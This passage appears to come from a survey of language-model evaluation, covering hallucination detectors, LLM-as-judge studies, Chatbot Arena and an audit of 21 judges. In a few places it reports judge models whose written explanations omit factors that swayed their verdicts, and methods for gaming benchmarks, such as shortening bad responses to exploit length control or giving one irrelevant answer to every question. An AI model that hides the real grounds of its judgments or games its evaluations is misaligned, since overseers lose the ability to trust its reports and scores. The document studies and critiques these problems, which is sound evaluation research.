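ROUGE marked most of the correct answers as wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so neither row gives an error rate for ordinary answers. But ROUGE and the judge also differed on the full set of 3,610 questions, where Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge.

### The detectors with better labels

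Janiak and colleagues then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words, and Eigenscore how much its internal states vary across several answers. The last row is simply the number of tokens in the answer. These are the average AUROCs over three question sets:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
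|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length outperforms all three detectors for both models. This is because, under the formula above, ROUGE marks long answers as wrong, so a detector that flags long answers matches its labels. With judge labels, semantic entropy performs best for both models, and its score changes less than Eigenscore's.

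Perplexity had the largest fall of any published detector, from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on the Google queries. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9% because they divide the difference by the lower score, but it is 31% of the original score. Neither percentage is very informative, because random guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

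Length is still a useful signal, because answers the judge marked wrong did tend to be longer. When the prompt included five short example answers, the average length of the ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. That beat Eigenscore for Mistral but not for Llama, while semantic entropy did better than length for both, with 0.773 and 0.732. A new detector should therefore at least beat a word count, which some published ones can't do reliably.

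The problem extends beyond ROUGE. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that any factor that biases both the detector and the labels distorts AUROC rankings. They compared seven ways of labeling answers and found that language-model judges were the least biased by length.

### What a judge's mistakes do

Judges make mistakes too, and their effect is easy to work out if the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Let a be the share of answers labeled wrong that are really correct, and b the share labeled correct that are really wrong. Then:

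measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Random mistakes therefore lower a good detector's score toward 0.5. The judge marked 91 of the 200 answers as wrong, but 24 of those were correct, so a is 0.26. It accepted the other 109, but 3 of those were wrong, so b is 0.03. With labels like these, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would get 0.71. The effect on ordinary answers should be smaller, since the sample had so many disputed cases, but the judge-based scores in the table may well be somewhat too low.

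The formula also shows that ROUGE's mistakes weren't random. Random mistakes at ROUGE's error rates on the same sample would reduce a true AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.59. Several detectors instead scored higher with ROUGE labels than with the judge's, which can happen only if ROUGE's mistakes are correlated with something that the detectors also respond to.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how label errors affect detection, using a benchmark that includes three deliberately corrupted sets of labels. The errors lowered detection performance. A basic judge was competitive with the specialized detectors.

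### Cheaper detectors

Semantic entropy is expensive because it needs several answers to every question. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that needs only one. Each time a model picks a token, the entropy of its token probabilities is low if one token dominates. Their Calibrated Entropy Score takes the mean and the maximum of these entropies over an answer. It converts each to a percentile, F, using the token entropies from a set of earlier answers, and combines them:

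score = √(F(mean) × F(maximum))

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each combination. Averaging the eight AUROCs for the two models they report in detail gives:

| Detector | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, counting answers | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | 0.66 | 0.68 |

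Across all the models, the new score beat semantic entropy in 72% of the comparisons with a fraction of the computation. For these two models, its advantage over plain perplexity was tiny, at most about 0.02 on any question set.

Semantic entropy also did far worse than in 2024. The labels came from GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, and the main text reports no comparison with human labels, though an appendix tests the effect of noisy labels. Label errors could explain part of the fall. But for random errors alone to lower 0.79 to 0.58, a and b would have to add up to 0.72, which would make the labels nearly useless. The models and questions also differed, so the two studies don't show how much semantic entropy's performance has declined.

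Some test sets make detection too easy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran 22 detectors on six datasets for *PARALLAX*. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so the tested model doesn't write either. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that the researchers designed scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

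The two remaining datasets contain answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, which the paper describes as labeled by an automatic judge, the researchers' detector and an older one, SAPLMA, both scored 0.91. On RAGTruth, which experts labeled, they scored 0.47 and 0.46, no better than guessing. RAGTruth also tests a different skill, faithfulness to retrieved passages, so the judge may not explain the gap. Comparing the wording alone scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so some of the 0.91 may have come from style. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method exceeded 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results list one at 0.78. They tested semantic entropy only indirectly, through two classifiers trained to predict it from the model's internal states, which scored between 0.49 and 0.67.

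### Errors that survive rewording

A single AUROC also doesn't show which errors a detector finds. For *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. They classed an error as recoverable if any version produced the correct answer, and as persistent if none did and the model never expressed doubt. In the remaining cases, the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once. They call persistent errors "confabulations", a word that Farquhar and colleagues used for errors that change from one sample to the next.

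They applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from SimpleQA and a trivia set. Inviting the models to say "I don't know" in one of the instructions made a great difference:

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
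| Missed by detectors, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The last two rows are averages for seven methods based on uncertainty, which were given only the original question. These methods missed half of the errors that remained persistent after the invitation. Such errors were only 4% of the total, but they are the ones where the model kept giving a false answer even when it could easily have declined.

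Kim and colleagues argue that the detectors mostly measure expressed doubt, which they don't count as hallucination. This is a fair warning about many test sets. For instance, Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Google queries when its prompt included sample answers. A detector could be credited with detecting a hallucination when it flags "I don't know", even though readers can recognize a refusal without a detector.

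But the argument goes too far for the cases in the last column. A question went there if the model expressed doubt even once, under any version of the prompt, so the model may have given a confident false answer to the original prompt, which a user would want flagged.

Kim and colleagues labelled answers as correct or incorrect by matching them with the reference. The human checks they describe covered the machine-written paraphrases, not these labels. Semantic entropy wasn't among the 14 methods they tested, but SelfCheckGPT, which also compares several sampled answers, was. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's internal states detected persistent errors best. This is plausible, because comparing a model's answers can't reveal an error that is the same in all of them.

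## MT-Bench: a language model in place of human raters

A request for a travel blog post has no reference answer, and checking the post's facts won't show whether people would enjoy reading it. For requests like this, evaluators usually ask people which of two responses they prefer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4 could make these choices in their place.

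MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, with ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, math and coding. Every question has two turns. One question first asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of anonymous answers and cast about 3,000 votes for the first answer, the second or a tie.

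GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and any other result counted as a tie. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
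| Second turn, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| First turn, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Second turn, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

Zheng and colleagues argue that GPT-4 can replace human raters if it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. A 2026 study, described in the next section, reran the test with newer models as judges.

### What the 85% leaves out

The 85% covers only the 859 of 1,343 first-turn comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner. In the other 484, at least one of them called a tie, and the published figures imply that both did in only about a third of these. Two people agreed no more often on ties, so GPT-4 still compares well with a person. But 85% overstates how often GPT-4 would match someone's verdict on an ordinary pair of answers.

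Agreement also depends on how closely matched the two models are. Excluding ties, it was about 70% for the most closely matched pairs and nearly 100% for the most unequal. Developers usually want to compare a model with a close rival or its own previous version, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

Agreement between two people is a fairly low standard, too. Suppose that 90% of people prefer the same answer to every question. Two people chosen at random will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random person 90% of the time. The real figures were similar. Without ties, individual first-turn votes matched the majority 90% of the time, so GPT-4's 85% was about halfway between an ordinary person and the best possible judge. With ties, the ceiling was 81% and GPT-4 reached 66%. (Both ceilings are a little too high, because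 each person's own vote counts toward the majority.)

A bigger problem is that two raters can have the same agreement rate but make different kinds of mistakes. If people's mistakes are mostly random, they cancel out over thousands of votes. A single judge's mistakes may all be in the same direction, and collecting more of its verdicts won't correct them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that testing a judge only by its agreement with people can hide such biases. Three of the four judges it compared had a bias related to length.

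Whose preferences set the standard also matters. The graduate students worked from instructions much like GPT-4's prompt, which probably raised agreement. When their votes differed from GPT-4's, the students saw its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. It may equally show that a fluent explanation is persuasive, since the students saw no argument for the other side.

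### Preferred answers and correct answers

Preference is unreliable when one answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten math questions, with each pair shown in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct.

GPT-4 sometimes made this mistake on problems it could solve. In one, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Asked directly, GPT-4 gave the right total, $280. As a judge, it got the three subtotals right ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295, the total in one of the two answers it was judging.

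Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6 of 20, but it still often copied mistakes from the answers. Having it solve the problem in a separate request, then adding that solution to the judging prompt as a reference answer, reduced the failures to 3. Because the reference came from GPT-4 itself, this method can't help with problems that GPT-4 can't solve.

*JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. A GPT-4o judge that first wrote its own reference answer scored 57% overall, little better than guessing. Newer models do much better on such problems, but the result shows that 85% agreement with human preferences is weak evidence that a judge can spot errors.

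### Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues also introduced Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can type a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors bring their own questions, so developers can't train a model on a fixed list.

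To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out in *Chatbot Arena*. It gives each language model a strength, ξ, and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A wins 75% of its votes against B, its odds are 3 to 1, and the two strengths differ by ln 3, or 1.10. If B also wins 75% against C, the formula predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or 90%, even if no one has compared the two directly. That prediction can be wrong if, for example, C is unusually good at the kind of question A handles badly.

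Arena originally used Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every game. It later switched to Bradley-Terry, which made the ratings much more stable, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that ran the site. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits a chess player who is improving but not a fixed version of a model.

The published scores still look like chess ratings, with a 75% win rate corresponding to a gap of 191 points. The gaps at the top are far smaller. In early September 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 ± 5 points, Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4, and Kimi K3 twelfth with 1489. The leader's two-point advantage over second place is well within the margin of error. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat Kimi K3 in about 53% of votes that weren't ties.

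To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 comparisons for each of two pairs of models. Two graduate students judged them again without seeing the models' names, and fact-checked the answers with a search engine. GPT-4 judged them as well:

| Agreement between | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and each fact-checker | 73% and 78% | 74% and 83% |
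| GPT-4 and each fact-checker | 81% and 79% | 76% and 79% |
| The two fact-checkers | 90% | 79% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute the voters' lower agreement mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama 2 in 81% of the public votes and in 87% to 89% of the fact-checkers' verdicts, so the voters somewhat overrated Llama 2. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the voters did. This is decent evidence for replacing website visitors with a model judge, but weaker evidence for replacing fact-checkers with one.

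The ranking has other weaknesses. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized Arena for letting some companies test models privately and choose which scores to publish. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. The top ten models in September were only about 15 points apart. Arena also runs a paid evaluation service, which had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

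### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor the answer in a particular place. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which produced two similar answers, and showed the pair to three judges in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |
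| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |

(The remaining verdicts were in the wrong format.)

This test was deliberately hard, because the two answers were sometimes almost indistinguishable. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdict stayed the same 99% of the time. Position bias therefore affects verdicts most when the models are similar in quality. It was also worse in writing, where GPT-4 was consistent 42% of the time, than in math and coding, where the figure was 86%.

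The standard remedy, judging every pair in both orders, stops the order from deciding a winner, but it turns many close comparisons into ties and doubles the number of judgments. Choosing the order at random requires only one judgment per pair, and the bias roughly cancels out over many questions. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

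### Verbosity bias and AlpacaEval

Verbosity bias is a tendency to favor longer answers regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the list items and put the reworded items before the originals, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%.

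Few models pad their answers so crudely, so GPT-4's good result was too reassuring. On AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, more natural differences in length had a large effect on scores. The benchmark has 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's responses with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score is its average probability of winning. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be either concise or detailed and compared these responses with its ordinary ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

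Their remedy is to estimate how the judge would have voted if both responses had been the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's past verdicts:

log-odds of winning = (θm − θb) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) × γx

In the first term, θm and θb are the general strengths of the model and the baseline. The second term is the effect of length. In it, d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how much length affects this model's chances. The tanh function levels off, so an extra paragraph matters less when a response is already much longer than the other. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γx, which can affect the two models differently.

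To get the adjusted win rate, they set d to zero, which removes the second term (the length term), and average the predictions over all 805 instructions. Suppose the first and third terms add up to −0.4 for some instruction and the length term is +0.69. The judge would favor the model with 57% probability, but with only 40% at equal length.

With this adjustment, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models changed as well:

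| Model | Average length | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |

Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so chance could still explain it. Arena is also an imperfect standard here, because its voters may like long answers too. Arena now adjusts its ranking for style, according to its *FAQ*.

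The regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model's longer responses are better because they contain something the user needs, the adjustment may take away credit the model deserves. HealthBench, covered in a later section, adjusts its rubric-based scores for length.

Length control also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad responses to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's responses, the win rate was 25.9% with a simple version of the adjustment. Penalizing large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still above the 3.7% the same responses got without length control. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that giving the same irrelevant response to every question could achieve a top-ranked win rate on benchmarks of this kind.

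### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output or that of related models. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. But the judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether the judges showed self-preference.

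A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference alone doesn't show bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using math, multiple-choice and programming questions, whose answers a program can check. They compared pairs in which only one answer, the judge's own or another model's, was correct. On the math problems, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the other models rarely solved a problem that Qwen had missed.

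The 86% looks like favoritism, but there is another explanation. These are problems that the judge got wrong, so it may be unable to recognize a correct answer to them from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions that the judge had answered worse than a reference model and found other models that had also done worse. They then measured:

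favoritism = probability of choosing its own bad answer − probability of choosing another model's bad answer

The opponent in both comparisons is the same better answer. A judge that is merely confused should score about zero. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Test | Chose its own wrong answer | Favoritism (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
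| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction, so most of what earlier methods measured was probably ordinary error on hard questions. Some of the larger judges still had a bias of about 20 points, which is enough to change a close ranking, although the estimate for Qwen on math is based on only 20 questions.

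The control isn't perfect, because one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. A judge that made a mistake when answering may well repeat it when judging, and so favor its own answer without recognizing it. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis using only answers from other models that reached the same wrong result. The findings were similar but less precise.

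An evaluator can at least hide from the judge who wrote each answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no correct answers and found that the judges' self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden from them. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another's, even if the label was false.

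Another common remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Dubois and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on five models with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and all three judges ranked the models in the same order. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 32.7% and 28.2% from the other two, but it also gave Claude 3 Opus a higher win rate than Opus gave itself. But using a different family doesn't guarantee neutrality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave similarly to them, regardless of who made those models.

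### Reasons that judges don't give

Zheng and colleagues saw a judge's written explanations as one of its advantages, because people can read them to see why an answer won. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations mention everything that influenced the verdict.

The researchers gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt included a made-up label for each response, such as one saying it came from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the judge again. The shift is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the first response before the swap, minus the percentage after it. If a judge chose the first response in 60 of 100 pairs when it had the newer date and in 30 when it had the older one, the shift would be 30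 percentage points. The researchers also counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned the labels.

These are results for the date labels:

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: date mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

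Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date. Labels calling one author educated and the other uneducated shifted Qwen3's verdicts on stories by 74 points, and 13% of its explanations mentioned them. Across all the labels and judges, the average shift was about 18 points for factual answers, where 10% of explanations mentioned the labels, and 23 points for stories, where 2% did.

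Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had little effect, with no consistent direction. Qwen3 still mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, although the shift there was only 3 points. Explanations can therefore include factors that barely affected the verdict, as well as omit ones that influenced it.

Preferring the newer answer is more defensible for factual questions, where an answer from 1950 may well be out of date, than for stories, which don't get worse with age. The shift is also a net figure, so it would be zero if swapping the labels changed ten verdicts in each direction, and a small shift doesn't prove that a judge ignored the label. The judges are also older models, and they saw explicit labels that a careful evaluator would leave out of the prompt.

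The result still weakens the case for checking a judge by reading its explanations, because GPT-4o's explanations would not have shown that the dates mattered. Swapping the labels and running the judge again revealed the effect, just as reversing the order of the answers reveals position bias.

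## An audit of 21 language-model judges

The judges in the MT-Bench study date from 2023. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 later models from nine developers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They checked separately whether each judge agreed with the answer key, whether it gave the same verdict when a judgment was repeated, and whether the order or length of the responses influenced it. Their main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which is designed to remove chance agreement. Chance agreement explains less than half of that gap.

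### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa has the same form as Scott's π, which Chandak and colleagues used to compare grading methods:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is again the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. The difference is that kappa calculates Pe from each rater's own label rates, while π uses their combined rates. Suppose that a judge and a person each pick the better response in 100 pairs:

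| | Person picks the first | Person picks the second |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the first | 45 | 10 |
| Judge picks the second | 5 | 40 |

The judge and the person agree on 85 of 100 pairs, so Po is 0.85. The judge picks the first response 55% of the time and the person 50%. By chance, both would pick the first in 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of pairs and both would pick the second in 22.5%. Pe is therefore 0.50, and kappa is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70.

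With two equally common labels, Pe is 0.50, so kappa is 2 × Po − 1. The gap between agreement and kappa is then 1 − Po, which is 15 points at 85% agreement and 5 points at 95%.

Kappa is uninformative if the answer key has only one label. RewardBench, one of the benchmarks in the audit, pairs a good response with a worse one, and a common way of loading its data always puts the good one first. Po and Pe then both equal the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first response, so kappa is 0 for any judge that makes a mistake. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the responses within each pair to get usable results.

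### Three benchmarks, three rankings

The audit used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with human votes, 350 pairs from JudgeBench in which one response is correct and the other isn't, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. All judges ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable token at each step. To put the judges on an equal footing, Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the reasoning that many newer models do before answering, so these models might do better in normal use. Here are six of the 21:

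| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench κ | RewardBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 | 79.1% | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 0.834 |
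| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 69.6% | 0.372 | 0.798 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. The paper's summary gives the largest change as 14 places, but its table of ranks shows 15. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stay near the top on all three benchmarks.

Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the judges in 5th to 17th place on MT-Bench are all within 0.035 of each other on kappa. Llama's 66% on JudgeBench, however, is a real weakness that did not show up in its MT-Bench result.

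### Where the missing points went

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, agreement is 0.849 and kappa is 0.511. If both numbers covered the same pairs, the formula would require:

Pe = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

Chance agreement is 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. For it to reach 0.69 with two labels, the judge and the voters would both have to favor the same label, each choosing it about 81% of the time, and nothing suggests that MT-Bench labels are that unbalanced. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but with that value, agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77.

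Ties are the most likely explanation. The paper defines raw agreement to exclude pairs that people called a tie. Kappa seems to include them, since the paper compares each judge with the full set of human labels and lists the MT-Bench labels as A, B and tie.

An invented example shows that this is enough to produce the published numbers. Suppose people prefer the first response in 40 of 100 pairs, the second in 40, and call 20 ties, while the judge picks each response 50 times and never calls a tie. If the judge matches people on 85% of the 80 pairs with a winner, it agrees with them on 68 of the 100. Chance agreement (Pe) is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so kappa is 0.28/0.60, or 0.47, which is within the 21 judges' range of 0.376 to 0.511. The example also fits the 2023 results, in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time with ties excluded and 66% with ties included.

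To see how much of the gap chance explains, we can compare the average gap on each benchmark with the gap that two equally common labels would produce:

| Benchmark | Average agreement | Average gap | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 39 points | 17 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 24 points | 21 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 10 points | 9 points |

Chance accounts for about 17 points of the 39-point gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, and the treatment of ties probably accounts for most of the rest. On the other two benchmarks, whose answer keys contain no ties, chance explains nearly the whole gap. The published MT-Bench gap makes the judges look worse than they are. Norman and colleagues are right to recommend kappa, but it should be calculated on the same pairs as the agreement figure reported with it.

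### Why correctness separates judges better

Agreement on MT-Bench ranges from 79% to 85% across the 21 judges, compared with 64% to 96% on JudgeBench. MT-Bench records people's preferences, which differ. In the original data, even a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched individual votes only about 90% of the time. The best judges are close to that limit, so a better judge could score only slightly higher.

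*JudgeBench* has no such limit, because each pair has a right answer. GPT-4o answered hard questions several times, and *JudgeBench* keeps only the questions that got both right and wrong answers. They test knowledge (154 pairs), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42). Because one model wrote both responses in a pair, they have a similar style and a judge can't favor its own. It has to work out which answer is correct, and that depends heavily on whether it can solve the problem.

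This method selects questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, so the benchmark may be unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the audit. That score isn't comparable with JudgeBench's own results, because the audit's agreement test used one verdict per pair. JudgeBench presents each pair in both orders and gives credit only if the judge picks the correct response at least once and never picks the wrong one, so two ties count as a failure.

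With 350 pairs, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 2 points. JudgeBench can therefore clearly distinguish Llama 3.3 70B from MiniMax M2.7, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro from Claude Opus 4.6.

### Perfectly consistent and still biased

A judge that always picks the first response is perfectly reliable, in that it gives the same verdict every time an evaluator repeats the request. But its verdicts contain no information about quality, because they depend only on the order of the responses. If the evaluator swaps the two, the judge picks the other one.

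Two real judges in the audit had a milder version of this problem. Norman and colleagues sent each request three to five times and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha (the "test-retest" column). The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the order did. Position bias compares how often each position won:

| Judge | Test-retest | Flip rate | Position bias |
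|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit and had the strongest position bias. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often when the order of the answers changed, but its changes favored the two positions about equally. It was also the least repeatable judge, so many of those changes were probably random. Averaging over many questions would reduce the effect of MiniMax's errors much more than that of Qwen's.

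The position-bias figures seem too large for the paper's formula, which measures how far the first position's share of wins is from 0.5. When every pair appears in both orders, a judge that never flips gives each position half of the wins. Flips on 18.9% of pairs could raise the first position's share to at most 59.5%, a bias of 0.095. Qwen's 0.192 is about twice that, so it may be the difference between the two positions' shares. The judges would rank the same under either formula.

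Most judges flipped more often on harder questions. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. A judge that can't identify the right answer may be relying on position instead. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually identified the right answer, flipped on only about 2% of the JudgeBench pairs.

### Sending the same request again

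Other 2026 studies looked at repeatability in more detail. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two good responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at the default temperature of 1. The flip rate here is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict / number of trials)

The flip rate averaged 13.6%. About half of the tasks averaged 3%, while the rest averaged 24%. The highest rate was 56%, which can be above 50% because a tie is a third verdict. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

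A judge's verdict from a single trial matched its majority verdict across all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Using the majority of 3 trials raised this to about 90%, and using 11 trials raised it to 95%. On the less stable tasks, reaching even 90% took 15 trials. Yagubyan describes the mismatches as incorrect outcomes, but a judge's majority verdict can also be wrong.

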